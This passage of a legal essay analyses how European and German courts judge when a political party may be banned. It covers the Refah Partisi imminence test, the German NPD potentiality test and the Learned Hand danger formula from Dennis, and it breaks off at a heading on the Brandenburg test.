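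On the third question, Erbakan had said in two speeches in 1993 that citizens should be able to choose their own legal system. The Grand Chamber took this to be a plan to put each religious community under its own private law, with sharia for the Muslim majority. It held that such a system would discriminate by religion and that sharia is incompatible with the basic principles of democracy. Some Refah politicians had also hinted at using force. In April 1994 Erbakan asked whether the change to a "just order" would be peaceful or bloody. In May 1997 a Refah member of parliament said that blood would flow if anyone tried to close the country's religious secondary schools.

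Moe objects that the judges relied on stereotypes and treated the views of a fundamentalist minority as Islam itself. Judge Kovler, one of the seventeen, agreed with the result but regretted that his colleagues had not looked more closely at legal pluralism, since some democracies let minorities follow their own family law. In one of the speeches, Erbakan gave the modest example of letting a Muslim marry before a mufti and a Christian in church, which several European countries allow. The Grand Chamber answered that Refah wanted much more than religious weddings, and mentioned polygamy and the privileges of men in divorce and inheritance.

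This dispute also affects whether the threat was imminent, because if Refah only wanted optional religious marriage, its closeness to power posed no danger. Moe concedes that the threats of violence might have supported a "slender case" for a ban, since Turkey was polarised and had recently gone through political violence. Such a case would have avoided a ruling on the nature of Islam, but it would have depended on a handful of remarks.

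### Neither too early nor too late

The Grand Chamber held in paragraph 102 that a state does not have to wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out an undemocratic policy, as long as the danger is "sufficiently established and imminent". National courts must establish the danger after detailed scrutiny, under strict supervision from Strasbourg. In paragraph 103, the Grand Chamber added that states must protect people's rights against private bodies as well as their own officials, and that a preventive ban can therefore be a way of meeting a state's obligations under the Convention.

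Paragraph 107 then asks whether Refah could have been a threat when Turkey dissolved it. These are the figures that the European Court of Human Rights had on the party's support:

| Date | Vote or poll | Refah's result |
|---|---|---|
| March 1989 | Local elections | about 10% |
| 1991 | General election | 16.9%, 62 seats |
| December 1995 | General election | about 22%, 158 seats |
| November 1996 | Local elections | about 35% |
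| January 1997 | Opinion poll, if an election were held then | 38% |
| January 1997 | The same poll, for an election about four years later | 67% |

In paragraph 108 the judges concluded from these that Refah had the "real potential to seize political power" without a coalition partner to restrain it. The party could then have carried out any undemocratic programme it had.

Refah complained that Turkey was punishing it for old speeches. Paragraph 109 gives two reasons why a court may go back several years. A party's programme can become clear only gradually, as speeches accumulate, and its chances of winning power can grow in the meantime. The second reason is a good one. When Erbakan made his proposal in 1993, his party had 17% of the vote and no share in government. The proposal was more serious in 1997, even though he had not repeated it, because he was much more likely to be able to act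 on it.

In paragraph 110, the Grand Chamber concluded that it could not criticise the Turkish courts for not acting earlier, when they might have intervened before the danger was real. It also could not criticise them for not waiting until Refah was in power and introducing bills in parliament, because waiting would have put the political system and civil peace at risk. It found that Turkey had stayed within its margin of appreciation.

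The judges claimed only that January 1998 was an acceptable time to dissolve Refah, not that it was the right one. The margin of appreciation is officially "limited" for party bans, but in paragraph 100 the Grand Chamber also says that national authorities are better placed than an international court to choose the timing. In practice, this leaves states a good deal of freedom over timing, which the imminence test is supposed to control.

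It is also unclear what would have been too early. Turkey had moved much faster against other parties. It started proceedings against the United Communist Party and the Socialist Party within two weeks of their formation, and against the Kurdish party ÖZDEP within four months. ÖZDEP's founders dissolved it while the case was pending, to save its leaders from a ban on political activity. The Court found violations in all three cases, but mainly because nothing in the parties' programmes was undemocratic. The rulings therefore do not establish how early a state may act against a party whose aims really are undemocratic, even though the speed of the proceedings makes these cases look like clear examples of premature action.

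### The figures behind the "real potential"

The judgment puts the Turkish parliament at 450 seats, but the parliament elected in December 1995 had 550, because a constitutional amendment had enlarged it that summer. Refah's 158 seats were therefore 29% of the total, not 35%. The European Court of Human Rights' Chamber judgment, *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2001), contains the same mistake, although its remark that Refah's 157 remaining members held "nearly a third" of the seats only makes sense if there were 550.

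The error affects estimates of whether Refah could have governed alone. At the time, Turkey gave no seats to parties below 10% of the vote, which benefited the larger ones, and in 1995 Refah won 29% of the seats with 22% of the vote. At the same ratio, the 38% in the poll would have produced almost exactly half of the seats. If parliament had really had 450 seats, the same calculation would have given Refah about 60%. This is only a rough estimate because the ratio changes from one election to the next, but it suggests that Refah was on the edge of a majority in early 1997.

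The 35% from November 1996 is also weaker evidence than a national result, though the Grand Chamber treats it like one. Turkey held its regular local elections in 1989, 1994 and 1999, so the 1996 vote was partial, and the places that voted may not have resembled the country as a whole.

The poll's forecast of 67% for Refah in an election four years away seems to be weak evidence. Refah had never won a quarter of the vote in a general election, so it would have had to triple its support. People can tell pollsters how they would vote now, but they don't know how they will vote in four years, after events that nobody has foreseen. By the time of the dissolution, the poll was also a year old and Refah had lost office. The judges acknowledged the "uncertain nature of some opinion polls" but used the figure anyway. Kovler found it "rather strange" to see poll numbers in a legally binding judgment.

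The finding of a real potential probably still stands without the forecast, because a party with around 35% of the vote could at that time win a majority of seats in Turkey if enough of its rivals fell below the 10% threshold. But the remaining evidence shows only that Refah might have governed alone after the next election, while the 67% forecast makes this look almost certain. A court that wants to use polls could at least ask for several taken close to the date of its decision, and ignore long-range forecasts.

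### What "imminent" came to mean

In ordinary English, an imminent event is one that is about to happen. In January 1998, the next regular general election was almost three years away. Refah would have had to win it, form a government without partners and then pass laws that the Constitutional Court could have struck down. The Turkish constitution also bars parliament from amending the clause that makes the republic secular.

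The European Court of Human Rights inferred imminence from Refah's chances, which "made that danger more tangible and more immediate". But a danger does not become more immediate by becoming more likely. A driver who never has the brakes checked will probably crash one day, but the crash is not imminent. Refah's lawyers had argued in the Turkish proceedings that the case failed the American test of a "clear and present danger". The word "imminent" suggests a similar test, but the Grand Chamber required only a danger that was serious and fairly probable within a few years.

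The judges also passed over the obstacles Refah would have faced. They wrote that a "monopoly of political power" would have enabled Refah to establish its model of society, treating a parliamentary majority as a monopoly. The two were clearly different in Turkey, where the army had just helped to push an elected government out of office. A human rights court can hardly count on a coup as a safeguard of democracy, but the Constitutional Court was a legitimate obstacle, and the judges did not consider how long it could have held out against a Refah government.

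The looser meaning can be defended if a danger counts as imminent when it will soon be too late for a ban to work, even if the harm itself is years away. A party that governs alone can change the rules on party bans and influence who becomes a judge, which could make a later ban ineffective. This reading fits paragraph 110, where the judges worry about having to wait until Refah had seized power.

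Even so, the chance to act would have lasted at least until the next election. The Constitutional Court decided the whole case in less than eight months, so the prosecutor could have waited another year or two to see whether Refah's support held up in opposition, and still had time. An early election would have shortened this period, and Turkey has often had early elections, but the Grand Chamber did not make that argument or consider what Turkey would have lost by waiting a little longer.

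### A party that took no steps in office

Refah had almost a year in government to pursue its aims. According to Moe, it carried out no radical Islamist programme, apart from some symbolic measures and failed initiatives that turned part of the public against it. It even presided over closer military cooperation with Israel and a reduction in religious education, which its supporters presumably did not want.

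The three dissenting judges in the Chamber, Fuhrmann, Loucaides and Bratza, made this record central to their opinion. They reviewed the twelve acts and statements the Turkish court had relied on and found no evidence that Refah had taken any step towards a religious legal order, before or after entering government. They pointed out that Erbakan's speeches on legal systems were more than four years old when the party was dissolved. One charge concerned a change in civil servants' working hours during Ramadan. Every minister had approved the change, including those from the other party, and Turkish governments had made similar arrangements since 1981.

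The dissenters argued that if a state dissolves a party with an unobjectionable programme because of what individuals said, the evidence has to be particularly convincing. They did not deny that parties can hide their aims, or that secularism was vital to Turkish democracy. But the evidence in this case consisted of isolated remarks spread over about six years. The authorities had never prosecuted the three leaders for any of these remarks and, with one exception, had prosecuted the other speakers only after the dissolution proceedings began. The dissenters thought Turkey should have acted against the speakers if the speeches were dangerous.

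The Chamber majority replied that Turkey could no longer prosecute anti-secular speech because it had repealed the offence, with Refah's support. The dissenters answered that several of the statements had been made before the repeal. The majority also cited the 152 members of parliament who had kept their seats as a sign that the penalty was proportionate. The dissenters thought this was irrelevant because the party itself had lost its identity and its property.

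The Turkish government argued that Refah had never had the opportunity to take concrete steps because it had never held power alone. The Grand Chamber largely agreed, and thought it unrealistic to wait until Refah could write its real aims into a programme negotiated with a centre-right partner.

This reply is reasonable up to a point. A coalition partner, whether junior or senior, cannot do everything it wants, so moderate behaviour in a coalition does not prove moderate aims. But it means that Refah's year in office could hardly have counted in its favour. If Refah had started to introduce sharia, that would have been evidence against it, and when it did not, the judges attributed this to the coalition. They explained away the expulsions in a similar way. Refah could apparently have helped its case only by distancing itself from the speakers before anyone threatened it with dissolution.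 A party can at least meet that condition, but whether it does so is better evidence of its internal discipline than of how near the danger is.

The Grand Chamber's vote of seventeen to none in 2003 is weaker evidence against the dissenters' argument than it appears, because none of the three dissenters sat in the Grand Chamber, while two members of the Chamber majority, Costa and Türmen, did. Judges Ress and Rozakis joined the unanimous judgment but warned states not to conclude that a party loses its protection by committing minor illegalities or by campaigning to change a particular right. They insisted that dissolution must remain proportionate.

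### From Refah to the AKP

In December 1997, while the case was pending, some Refah politicians prepared for a ban by founding the Virtue Party, which most of Refah's members of parliament later joined. It won about 15% of the vote in April 1999, far below the 67% forecast for Refah. But the Virtue Party was a successor party under threat of its own ban, so its result is poor evidence of how Refah would have done. The Constitutional Court dissolved the Virtue Party too, in June 2001.

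The movement then split. The older leaders around Erbakan founded the Felicity Party. In August 2001, two weeks after the Chamber's judgment, a younger group founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP), led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who had been elected mayor of Istanbul for Refah. In November 2002 the AKP won 363 of the 550 seats with 34% of the vote, because many other parties fell below the 10% threshold. When the Grand Chamber held its final deliberation on 22 January 2003, Turkey's prime minister was Abdullah Gül, who had been a minister in Erbakan's government.

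The ban did not keep Refah's politicians out of power. The election result also supports the judges on one point, because the AKP governed alone with a smaller share of the vote than Refah had in the January 1997 poll. The dispute about the 67% forecast therefore matters less, though the judges could have cited the election result and did not.

It is much harder to tell whether the ban protected democracy. The AKP presented itself as conservative rather than Islamist and sought European Union membership. Perhaps the AKP's founders learned from the ban that the courts and the army would never allow Erbakan's programme, in which case the ban worked by changing the movement's aims. But the younger politicians may have wanted a broader party anyway, and the 2001 economic crisis discredited the parties then in government, which would have helped any credible opposition. One country's history is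 not enough to separate these explanations.

Turkish democracy declined under Erdoğan in later years, mostly through the concentration of power in the presidency and pressure on courts and the press. It did not decline through sharia or separate legal systems for each religion, the dangers on which the judges of 1998 based the ban. Anyone who takes the later history as proof that the judges were right would have to say that they correctly identified a dangerous movement but were mistaken about why it was dangerous.

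The AKP's experience also shows that it can remain possible to act against a party for years after it gains full power, longer than paragraph 110 assumes. In 2008, when the AKP had governed alone for more than five years, the Constitutional Court considered dissolving it. Six of the eleven judges voted to do so, one fewer than the law required. Two years later, with the AKP still in government, a constitutional amendment raised the majority needed for a dissolution from three-fifths of the judges to two-thirds, as the European Court of Human Rights' *HADEP and Demir v. Turkey* (2010) records. The fear that a ruling party will make itself harder to ban was therefore justified.

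### The test in later cases

Most of the later cases came from Turkey and concerned Kurdish parties. In *Yazar* (2002), decided ten months before the Grand Chamber's ruling, the Court found that the dissolution of the People's Labour Party (HEP) violated Article 11. It held that a party does not support terrorism just by advocating a principle, such as self-determination, that an armed group also advocates. Otherwise, only the armed group could advocate that principle.

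The case of the People's Democracy Party (HADEP) shows how little imminence can matter. HADEP won 4.2% of the vote in the 1995 general election and controlled 37 municipalities after the 1999 local elections, but it never entered parliament. In January 1999 the chief prosecutor applied to the Constitutional Court to dissolve the party. The prosecutor also asked the court twice to bar it from the elections that April, and the court refused. In March 2003, one month after the Refah ruling, the court dissolved HADEP for helping the PKK, the armed Kurdish organisation that Turkey was fighting.

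Much of the evidence against HADEP was weak. At a party congress in 1996, a masked man had replaced the Turkish flag with the PKK's, but he was not a member of the party, which said its congress had condemned him on the spot. Other members had called the army's campaign a "dirty war", or had let visitors watch a Kurdish television channel on party premises. The Turkish court also relied on criminal accusations that had never led to a conviction. In December 2010 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. HADEP's programme was peaceful, nothing showed that it had associated itself with the PKK's violence, and the Turkish court had set the threshold for dissolution too low.

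The judges never discussed whether HADEP was close to power or whether any danger was imminent. They did not need to, because a party without undemocratic aims or links to violence poses no such danger. In January 2016 the European Court found another violation in the case of the Democratic Society Party (DTP), a Kurdish party that had sat in parliament until the Constitutional Court dissolved it in December 2009.

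Spain is the main case in which a ban survived. Its Supreme Court dissolved Herri Batasuna and Batasuna in 2003 because of their links with the Basque terrorist organisation ETA, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld this in 2009. The judges repeated the three questions from the Refah case, but neither party had any prospect of governing Spain. The danger was near because ETA was killing people. The judges accepted that links between a party and a terrorist organisation can objectively be regarded as a threat to democracy, and confirmed this in the HADEP judgment.

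"Imminent" thus refers in Herri Batasuna's case to violence that is already going on, which is close to the ordinary sense of the word, but in Refah's to a good chance of winning an election in a few years. In 2000, three years before the Grand Chamber's ruling, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, issued guidelines that would restrict bans to parties that use or advocate violence. Refah would have been a doubtful case under them, because the references to force were ambiguous and the party had come to power and left it peacefully.

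The judges in these cases have used imminence to help justify a ban, but they never found that a party had undemocratic aims and that banning it was still a violation because the danger was too remote.

Transparency International Georgia, in an assessment of a complaint that seeks to ban Georgian opposition parties, counts only three party bans that the Strasbourg institutions have accepted: those on Refah, the party linked to ETA and Germany's Communist Party. The last was accepted in 1957 by the European Commission of Human Rights, which no longer exists. The assessment also says that every refusal to register a party has failed in Strasbourg, which is an overstatement, since in 2020 the court accepted Romania's refusal to register a party that called itself the successor of the old Communist Party. But it is right that a state that bans a party usually loses in Strasbourg.

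The European Court of Human Rights' *Overview of the Case-Law 2025* has no chapter on freedom of association, which suggests the year brought no leading judgment on a party ban. In the nearest recent ruling, on Russian organisations linked to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, the judges found that Russia had used the fight against extremism and money laundering as a pretext for eliminating the democratic opposition (PILA, *Coordinated Measures Against Navalnyy-Linked Organisations Found Unlawful and Abusive*, 2026). When a government acts in such bad faith, the banned group poses no real threat to democracy, so there is no need to ask about timing.

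A harder case may come from Moldova, whose Constitutional Court ordered the dissolution of the pro-Russian Shor party in June 2023. JURIST's *Moldova constitutional court rules pro-Russia opposition party ‘unconstitutional’* (2023) reports that the government based its case on illegal financing and the party's connection to the Kremlin. Daily Sabah's *ECtHR to review legality of Moldova govt ban on opposition Shor Party* (2024) reported in March 2024 that the Strasbourg court would examine the ban. Radio Moldova's *Moldova court orders dissolution of pro-Russian Chance Party* reports that a Moldovan appeal court has since dissolved a related party, Chance, whose leader also plans to go to Strasbourg. If the judges consider imminence in either case, they will have to decide how to measure how close a danger is when it comes from foreign money and influence. Vote shares and opinion polls are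 a poor guide to that kind of danger.

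## How the two tests differ, and whether they conflict

The German judges asked whether the NPD could succeed, and the Strasbourg judges asked whether the danger from Refah was imminent. The first question is about how likely the danger is and the second is about how soon it would come, so the second is not just a stricter version of the first. A danger can be near but unlikely, like a party with a one-in-twenty chance of winning next month's election, or distant but likely, like a party that will almost certainly govern in fifteen years because most young voters support it.

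How early a state should act also depends on how grave the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Grave harms are often irreversible, but not always. A government could ruin thousands of families with a discriminatory tax that the next parliament could still repeal. If the government abolished elections, voters could not elect a new parliament to restore them. The table compares what the three tests require on each point.

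| | Presumptive test (Germany, 1956) | Potentiality (Germany, 2017) | Imminence (Strasbourg, 2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Irrelevant | Success must be at least possible, on specific and weighty indications | A real chance of success; Refah might have governed alone |
| Nearness in time | Irrelevant | No stated limit | "Sufficiently imminent", which for Refah meant within a few years |
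| Gravity | The party must oppose the free democratic basic order | The same, with a narrower definition of that order | The party must want a society incompatible with democracy, and the penalty must be proportionate |
| Reversibility | No separate requirement | No separate requirement, but the judges feared a ban that came too late to enforce | No separate requirement, but the judges feared having to wait until Refah had seized power |

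The two courts now largely agree on gravity. Earlier German rulings counted many things as part of the free democratic basic order, from the multi-party system to freedom of religion, but in 2017 the German court cut the list to three principles. The legal scholar Lasse Schuldt, in *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* (2018), suspects that the Strasbourg court influenced this change. That court allows a party to campaign against the existing structure of the state as long as it does not harm democracy itself. A German party could now call for a centralised constitutional monarchy without risking a ban.

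The potentiality test has no stated time limit, though the judges may have implied one. They rejected the 1956 view that the court could ban a party even if it had no prospect of success "at any time in the foreseeable future". If the lack of such a prospect now prevents a ban, then a ban presumably requires that success be possible in the foreseeable future, which could mean five years or thirty.

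Both courts worried about a point after which a ban would no longer work, but neither required that point to be close. A party can therefore meet either test while the state still has plenty of time, as Refah arguably did.

### Does potentiality satisfy Strasbourg?

The Federal Constitutional Court uses the European Convention to help interpret the Basic Law, and it argued in the NPD ruling that its standard is "no less stringent" than Article 11 of the Convention. The judges did not need this argument to decide the case, because Article 11 limits bans and they were refusing one. Molier and Rijpkema, in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, call the passage "a shot across the bows", an early notice of when the German court thinks it may act. The tests can conflict only over a party that the German court would ban and the Strasbourg court would protect, so they did not conflict over the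 NPD.

Schuldt thinks the German argument fails and that the potentiality test appears to contradict European human rights law.

The German judges start from the fact that bans are preventive, as the Grand Chamber accepted in the Refah case. This is correct, but it excludes only the latest possible moment for a ban, when the party is already in office. It does not establish how much earlier a state may act, or whether a faint chance of success is enough.

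Schuldt replies that the sentence in which the Grand Chamber accepts preventive bans also calls for a danger that is "sufficiently established and imminent". He is right that the requirement exists, but that sentence does not quite make imminence a condition, because it says that a state need not wait for a takeover "even though" the danger is imminent. The requirement is clearer in the next sentence, which allows states to intervene where their courts have established "such a danger", and the Grand Chamber repeats it in its list of three questions.

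The meaning of the Strasbourg test is less clear. The German judges deny that a party's success has to be "immediately imminent" before a state may ban it. This makes sense if likelihood and time are treated separately, though Schuldt calls it "not comprehensible". The next regular election was still years away, so the Strasbourg judges cannot have meant that Refah was about to take over. Schuldt compares their test to the American "clear and present danger" test, which makes the Strasbourg test sound stricter about time than it was. His case is much stronger on likelihood, because Refah had a real chance of governing alone, which is far more than the German test's requirement that success be not entirely unlikely.

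The next premise is that states have some latitude on timing. Schuldt answers that the margin of appreciation is limited for party bans, and that states cannot choose whether to apply the imminence requirement. In Refah, the Grand Chamber gave Turkey generous freedom to judge whether a danger was near enough. The ruling does not support the further latitude the German court needs, which is to replace "near enough" with "possible".

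The German judges also rely on two Basque cases, the Batasuna ruling and a 2013 ruling on another party, Eusko Abertzale Ekintza – Acción Nacionalista Vasca. In both, the Strasbourg court accepted support for terrorism as a sufficient ground without considering how large or important these regional parties were. The German judges conclude that Strasbourg cannot always require a party to be close to power.

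Schuldt thinks they have misread these cases. Under the *Yazar* ruling of 2002, a party that wants to change the law must use legal and democratic means, and the change itself must be compatible with democracy. A state may act against a party that fails either condition. The Basque parties failed the first because of their links to ETA, so the court had no need to ask how close they were to power. That question arises only when a party pursues undemocratic aims peacefully, as Refah mostly did. This separation is a little too neat, because the Strasbourg judges did repeat the imminence question in the Batasuna case. But Schuldt is right on this premise, because the danger from ongoing terrorism is no guide to the danger from a peaceful party with a slim chance of winning.

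The German judges also cite cases in which the Strasbourg court found a violation and added that the party had no real chance of bringing about political change. These cases concerned two Kurdish parties in Turkey and a Macedonian organisation in Bulgaria. They suggest that a party's prospects matter, which counts against the presumptive test. But they do not support the potentiality test, because even if a party with no chance of success should not be banned, it does not follow that any chance is enough to justify a ban.

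### The weight of Weimar

The Strasbourg court considers a country's past when deciding whether a ban meets a pressing social need. The German judges therefore invoke Weimar here, as they did when they set their low threshold. Molier and Rijpkema read them as claiming that "sufficiently imminent" means "possible" when applied to Germany.

The dispute depends mostly on this premise, because the others show at most that Strasbourg is flexible, and only history could explain why Germany may act at a lower likelihood of success than Turkey did. Schuldt replies that in a 2005 ruling on a Romanian communist party, the Strasbourg judges were willing to consider the country's experience of totalitarian communism but held that such a context "cannot by itself justify" an interference. He also thinks historical arguments lose force as the totalitarian era recedes.

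The point about fading is only partly convincing. It weakens the claim that Germans are still especially prone to dictatorship, which was easier to believe in 1956. It is less effective against the concern that a small party can grow faster than a court can decide a case, since that could happen in any country at any time. But a risk common to all countries isn't a reason for a special German rule. In the Refah case, the Grand Chamber noted that totalitarian movements might do away with democracy after prospering under it, and that modern European history contains examples. It considered the imminence test appropriate in light of that history, so Germany would have to explain why the same history should count again and lower the threshold further.

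On balance, Schuldt seems to be right that potentiality, as worded, allows bans that the Refah ruling does not support. But he is too confident that it contradicts the case law, because Refah is the only party whose political strength has led the Strasbourg judges to find an imminent danger. The ruling shows that Refah's strength was enough, but not that half as much would have been too little. Adopting the imminence requirement would have avoided this problem. Kingreen, the constitutional lawyer who criticised the NPD ruling, argues that the German court could simply have done so, since both courts agree that risk matters.

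### Proportionality and the abuse clause

The Strasbourg court could also reject a German ban as disproportionate. The German judges played down this risk, observing that the court usually treats a ban as proportionate once it has found a pressing social need. They counted only two exceptions, both involving Kurdish parties with a few members who had endorsed force. In one, the 2016 Democratic Society Party case, the Strasbourg judges remarked that Turkey could have cut the party's state funding instead. The German judges answered that each country may decide which sanctions to have.

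That answer is weaker now that Germany can exclude a party from state funding. If it banned a party without first trying this, the party could ask in Strasbourg why the lesser measure would not have been enough. The government might have a good answer, for instance that the party relies on private donations, but it could no longer say that it had no alternative. Backes, in *Banning political parties in a democratic constitutional state*, argues that potentiality itself requires examining proportionality, even though the German court denies it. He considers the new threshold only moderately higher than the old one.

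Germany might try to avoid the question by relying on Article 17 of the Convention, which stops people from using Convention rights to destroy those rights. The European Commission of Human Rights used it in 1957 to reject the KPD's complaint, and so never examined how dangerous the party was. In effect, it applied the presumptive test at the European level. According to Molier and Rijpkema, the Strasbourg court has since applied Article 17 in cases of Holocaust denial, racism and totalitarian ideologies, which seem to fit the NPD. But the German judges mentioned the article only briefly, and the Grand Chamber in the Refah case said it would turn to Article 17 only after examining a ban under Article 11. Molier and Rijpkema expect that, without Article 17, Strasbourg would have found a ban on the NPD premature, in which case the two courts would have agreed about that party.

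### Is a vague threshold better?

Even if the Strasbourg court accepted the potentiality test, it might be a bad rule. In *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II*, James Hogan (2022) compares the three tests by their likely effects on parties and courts.

Hogan rejects the presumptive test as arbitrary. A party that wants a dictator is an easy case, but a party might instead propose voting rules that keep certain groups away from the polls, or cut public services that a persecuted minority depends on. To decide whether such a party is undemocratic enough to ban, Hogan argues, judges have to consider what its programme would do, and this leads them to ask whether the party would ever carry it out. But judges can estimate how grave the harm would be if the party carried out its programme without estimating whether it will get the chance. Hogan also has a simpler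 and better objection, which is that many parties with terrible aims do not threaten anyone's vote in a stable democracy.

Hogan thinks the potentiality test has an advantage over the imminence test because it is harder to predict. Under the imminence test, a party can compare its membership and election results with Refah's and settle at a size that is safe but still large enough to make its ideas seem normal. It might also grow so large that nobody dares to ban it. Under the potentiality test, a party cannot tell where the threshold is. Because people tend to be cautious when they face uncertain risks, Hogan expects undemocratic parties to stay smaller than the law strictly requires.

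This is plausible for some decisions and not for others. A party can decide not to open a youth wing or run a provocative campaign, but it cannot easily tell its voters to stay at home. Leaders worried about a ban would find it easier to change what they say in public than to give up votes, so the uncertainty may affect how openly a party states its aims more than how fast it grows. Hogan draws on general research about institutions and risk rather than a study of parties before and after 2017, and he admits that the NPD never visibly changed its behaviour. He suggests the AfD as the case to study.

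The potentiality test is also easier to abuse because it is vague. Hogan notes that "entirely unlikely" has no clear boundary. The NPD had hundreds of local councillors and a seat in the European Parliament, so it could conceivably have succeeded one day, and the judges who declined to ban it were already reading their own wording strictly. Later judges might read it more loosely, perhaps under pressure from a majority that wants to get rid of a competitor. Hogan therefore accepts the potentiality test only where the law protects something narrow and the court is independent.

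His example of a law that protects something broad is the Dutch provision that lets courts dissolve any association whose activities are contrary to "public order". In 1998 the courts used it to dissolve a small party, CP'86, for racist and xenophobic rhetoric, without discussing whether the party was anti-democratic. In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court used it to dissolve Martijn, an association that campaigned for the acceptance of sexual relationships between adults and children. Neither decision had much to do with protecting democracy. If a mere possibility of harm to public order were enough, many groups that never threatened an election would be unsure whether they could be dissolved.

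Hogan's most telling evidence on judicial independence comes from Germany. The case against the KPD took so long partly because several of the constitutional judges thought it was premature. The government responded by looking into ways to restructure the court's jurisdiction, and the judges ruled in 1956, once they were convinced that the government would not give up. Hogan thinks the court is much safer now, and cites a 2014 survey in which 86% of Germans said they trusted it. But trust can fall, and it would probably fall fastest among supporters of a party that the court was asked to ban.

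Pressure can also affect institutions other than courts. Henning Schäckelhoff, in *AfD and the politics of extremism classification in Germany*, reports statistical evidence that the domestic intelligence service is most likely to label the AfD's branches extremist where the party is electorally strongest. Officials might be reacting to a rival's success, or the most radical branches might happen to win the most votes. The pattern alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

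Hogan concludes that the potentiality test is defensible in Germany and that most other countries should keep to the imminence test. But if research found that later bans cause no serious backlash in Germany, he would prefer the country to move further towards the Strasbourg standard, supported by milder measures such as funding cuts.

### Looking smaller or larger

Any test that depends on a party's strength gives the party a reason to misrepresent that strength. Hogan takes this point from Judith Wise, who studied the Free German Workers' Party, a far-right group that was legally only an association. Such groups sometimes exaggerate their size to look legitimate and sometimes pretend to be small and fragmented to hide the threat they pose. Hogan argues that under the potentiality test, a party that is far from posing an imminent threat might be banned because it exaggerated its size. Looking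 small is safer, but the party then loses the respectability that comes with size.

The NPD did not behave this way. At the hearing in March 2016, when the party faced a ban, its chairman Frank Franz told the judges that membership had grown by 8% in the previous year. He may have thought that size was irrelevant, since the court announced the potentiality requirement only ten months later. But it is also hard for a party to tell a court that it is weak when its members, whom it wants to convince of its strength, can hear what it says.

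Some measures of strength are much easier to manipulate than others. A party reports its own membership and can move activists into formally separate clubs, but it cannot hide its share of the vote. A court can reduce the problem by relying mostly on election results and audited accounts, although this would make it slower to notice a movement that recruits heavily between elections. The presumptive test avoids the problem entirely, but a party facing that test has a strong reason to hide its aims, which are harder to check than its vote share.

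### A party at 12%

Suppose a German party wins 12% in a federal election, up from 7% four years earlier. In its training materials, the party proposes taking the vote away from naturalised citizens, and it works steadily towards this. It has no record of violence, and every other party refuses to govern with it. The next election is three years away.

Under the presumptive test, the court would ban the party because its aim violates human dignity and equal participation, and it actively pursues that aim. Neither the 12% nor the boycott would change the result.

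The result is less certain under the potentiality test, but a ban seems more likely than not. The boycott counts against a ban, as it did for the NPD. But the NPD was at 1% and shrinking, while this party has seats, money and a rising vote. If it gained another five points at each election, it would reach 22% in eight years, and other parties might find it hard to form governments without it. A court could hardly call its success entirely unlikely. Molier and Rijpkema might hesitate, as they do over their own example of a party with 15 of 100 seats.

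Under the imminence test, the ban would probably fail. The party has about half of Refah's share of the vote, has never been in government and cannot govern alone after the next election unless something extraordinary happens. The German government would have to rely on Weimar and the margin of appreciation. In a case like this, the outcome would depend on the disagreement between Schuldt and the German court.

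Small changes to the facts remove the conflict. If the party had 1% of the vote, neither test would allow a ban. If it had 30% and a partner willing to make its leader chancellor, both would probably allow one. If the party organised attacks on its opponents, its share of the vote would matter much less to either court.

The gap could also narrow over time. If this party kept growing at the same rate during a case as long as the second NPD case, it would be at about 16% when the judges ruled, closer to Refah's 22% but still well short of it.

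## Weighing premature against belated action

A state deciding whether to ban a party does not know whether the party would succeed without a ban. It will find out if it waits, but perhaps only once the party is in government. After a ban, it may never learn that the ban was unnecessary, because nobody can observe how the party would have fared. With the same information and procedures, a state can act too early less often only by acting too late more often, and vice versa.

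Botelho and Garoupa (2023), in *Regulating Parties by Constitutional Rules in Liberal Democracies*, treat the regulation of parties as a similar trade-off, between tolerating an anti-democratic party and punishing a democratic one. They consider punishing a democratic party the more serious mistake in a liberal democracy, but expect a country that has just emerged from a dictatorship to tolerate less. Under their scheme, banning a party like the NPD, which had anti-democratic aims but no prospects of achieving them, would count as a correct decision even though it would have been premature. A rule about timing has to include the party's chances as well as its aims.

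### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known attempt to combine the two comes from an American criminal case. In July 1948 federal prosecutors charged twelve leaders of the Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organise a group that does. The prosecutors did not claim that anyone had attempted a revolution. One defendant was too ill to stand trial. A jury convicted the other eleven in October 1949 after a nine-month trial.

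The appeal went to Learned Hand, chief judge of the federal appeals court in New York. Under Supreme Court precedent, the state could punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". According to an encyclopedia article on the case, *Dennis v. United States*, the government had offered no evidence of a present danger of revolution. Hand saw the problem as one of timing, according to Middle Tennessee State University's article *Dennis v. United States*, and asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy "must wait". He answered that courts must ask "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies the restriction of speech needed to avoid the danger.

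Discounting here means multiplying, so a danger that is half as likely counts half as much. Hand had used the same idea to define negligence in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the damage multiplied by its probability. Applied to politics, the formula allows a state to act against a very grave danger even if it is unlikely, and "present" no longer has a separate meaning. The University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States*, a course page, reports that Hand privately still preferred the more protective test he had proposed during the First World War, but felt bound by precedent.

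In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two, and Chief Justice Vinson and three other justices adopted Hand's formula. Yet two paragraphs earlier in their opinion, they had rejected the idea that "success or probability of success is the criterion". They reasoned that Congress may prevent even a doomed attempt at revolution because the attempt itself does so much damage.

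The two passages are consistent only if the "evil" is the attempt rather than its success. The four justices were discounting by the chance that the Communists would try, which is much higher than the chance that they would win. This makes *Dennis* closer to the German ruling against the KPD five years later than to the potentiality test. The formula is also weak because judges can change the result by choosing a different evil. As evidence of danger, Vinson cited the party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and international tension, most of which the defendants could not control.

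Justice Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but refused to apply any danger test. To apply one, he wrote, judges would have to predict how well Communist propaganda would work, when the party would think the time had come, and how fast the existing government would deteriorate. He called this "prophecy" and thought the answers would reflect only the judges' own political leanings. He also thought a government that has to wait for imminent action will move too late. So he relied on conspiracy law, under which the agreement is itself a crime. But he had little faith in the outcome, writing that "Communism will not go to jail with these Communists." The remark concerns a factor missing from Hand's formula, namely how much the measure would reduce the danger.

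### The Brandenburg test

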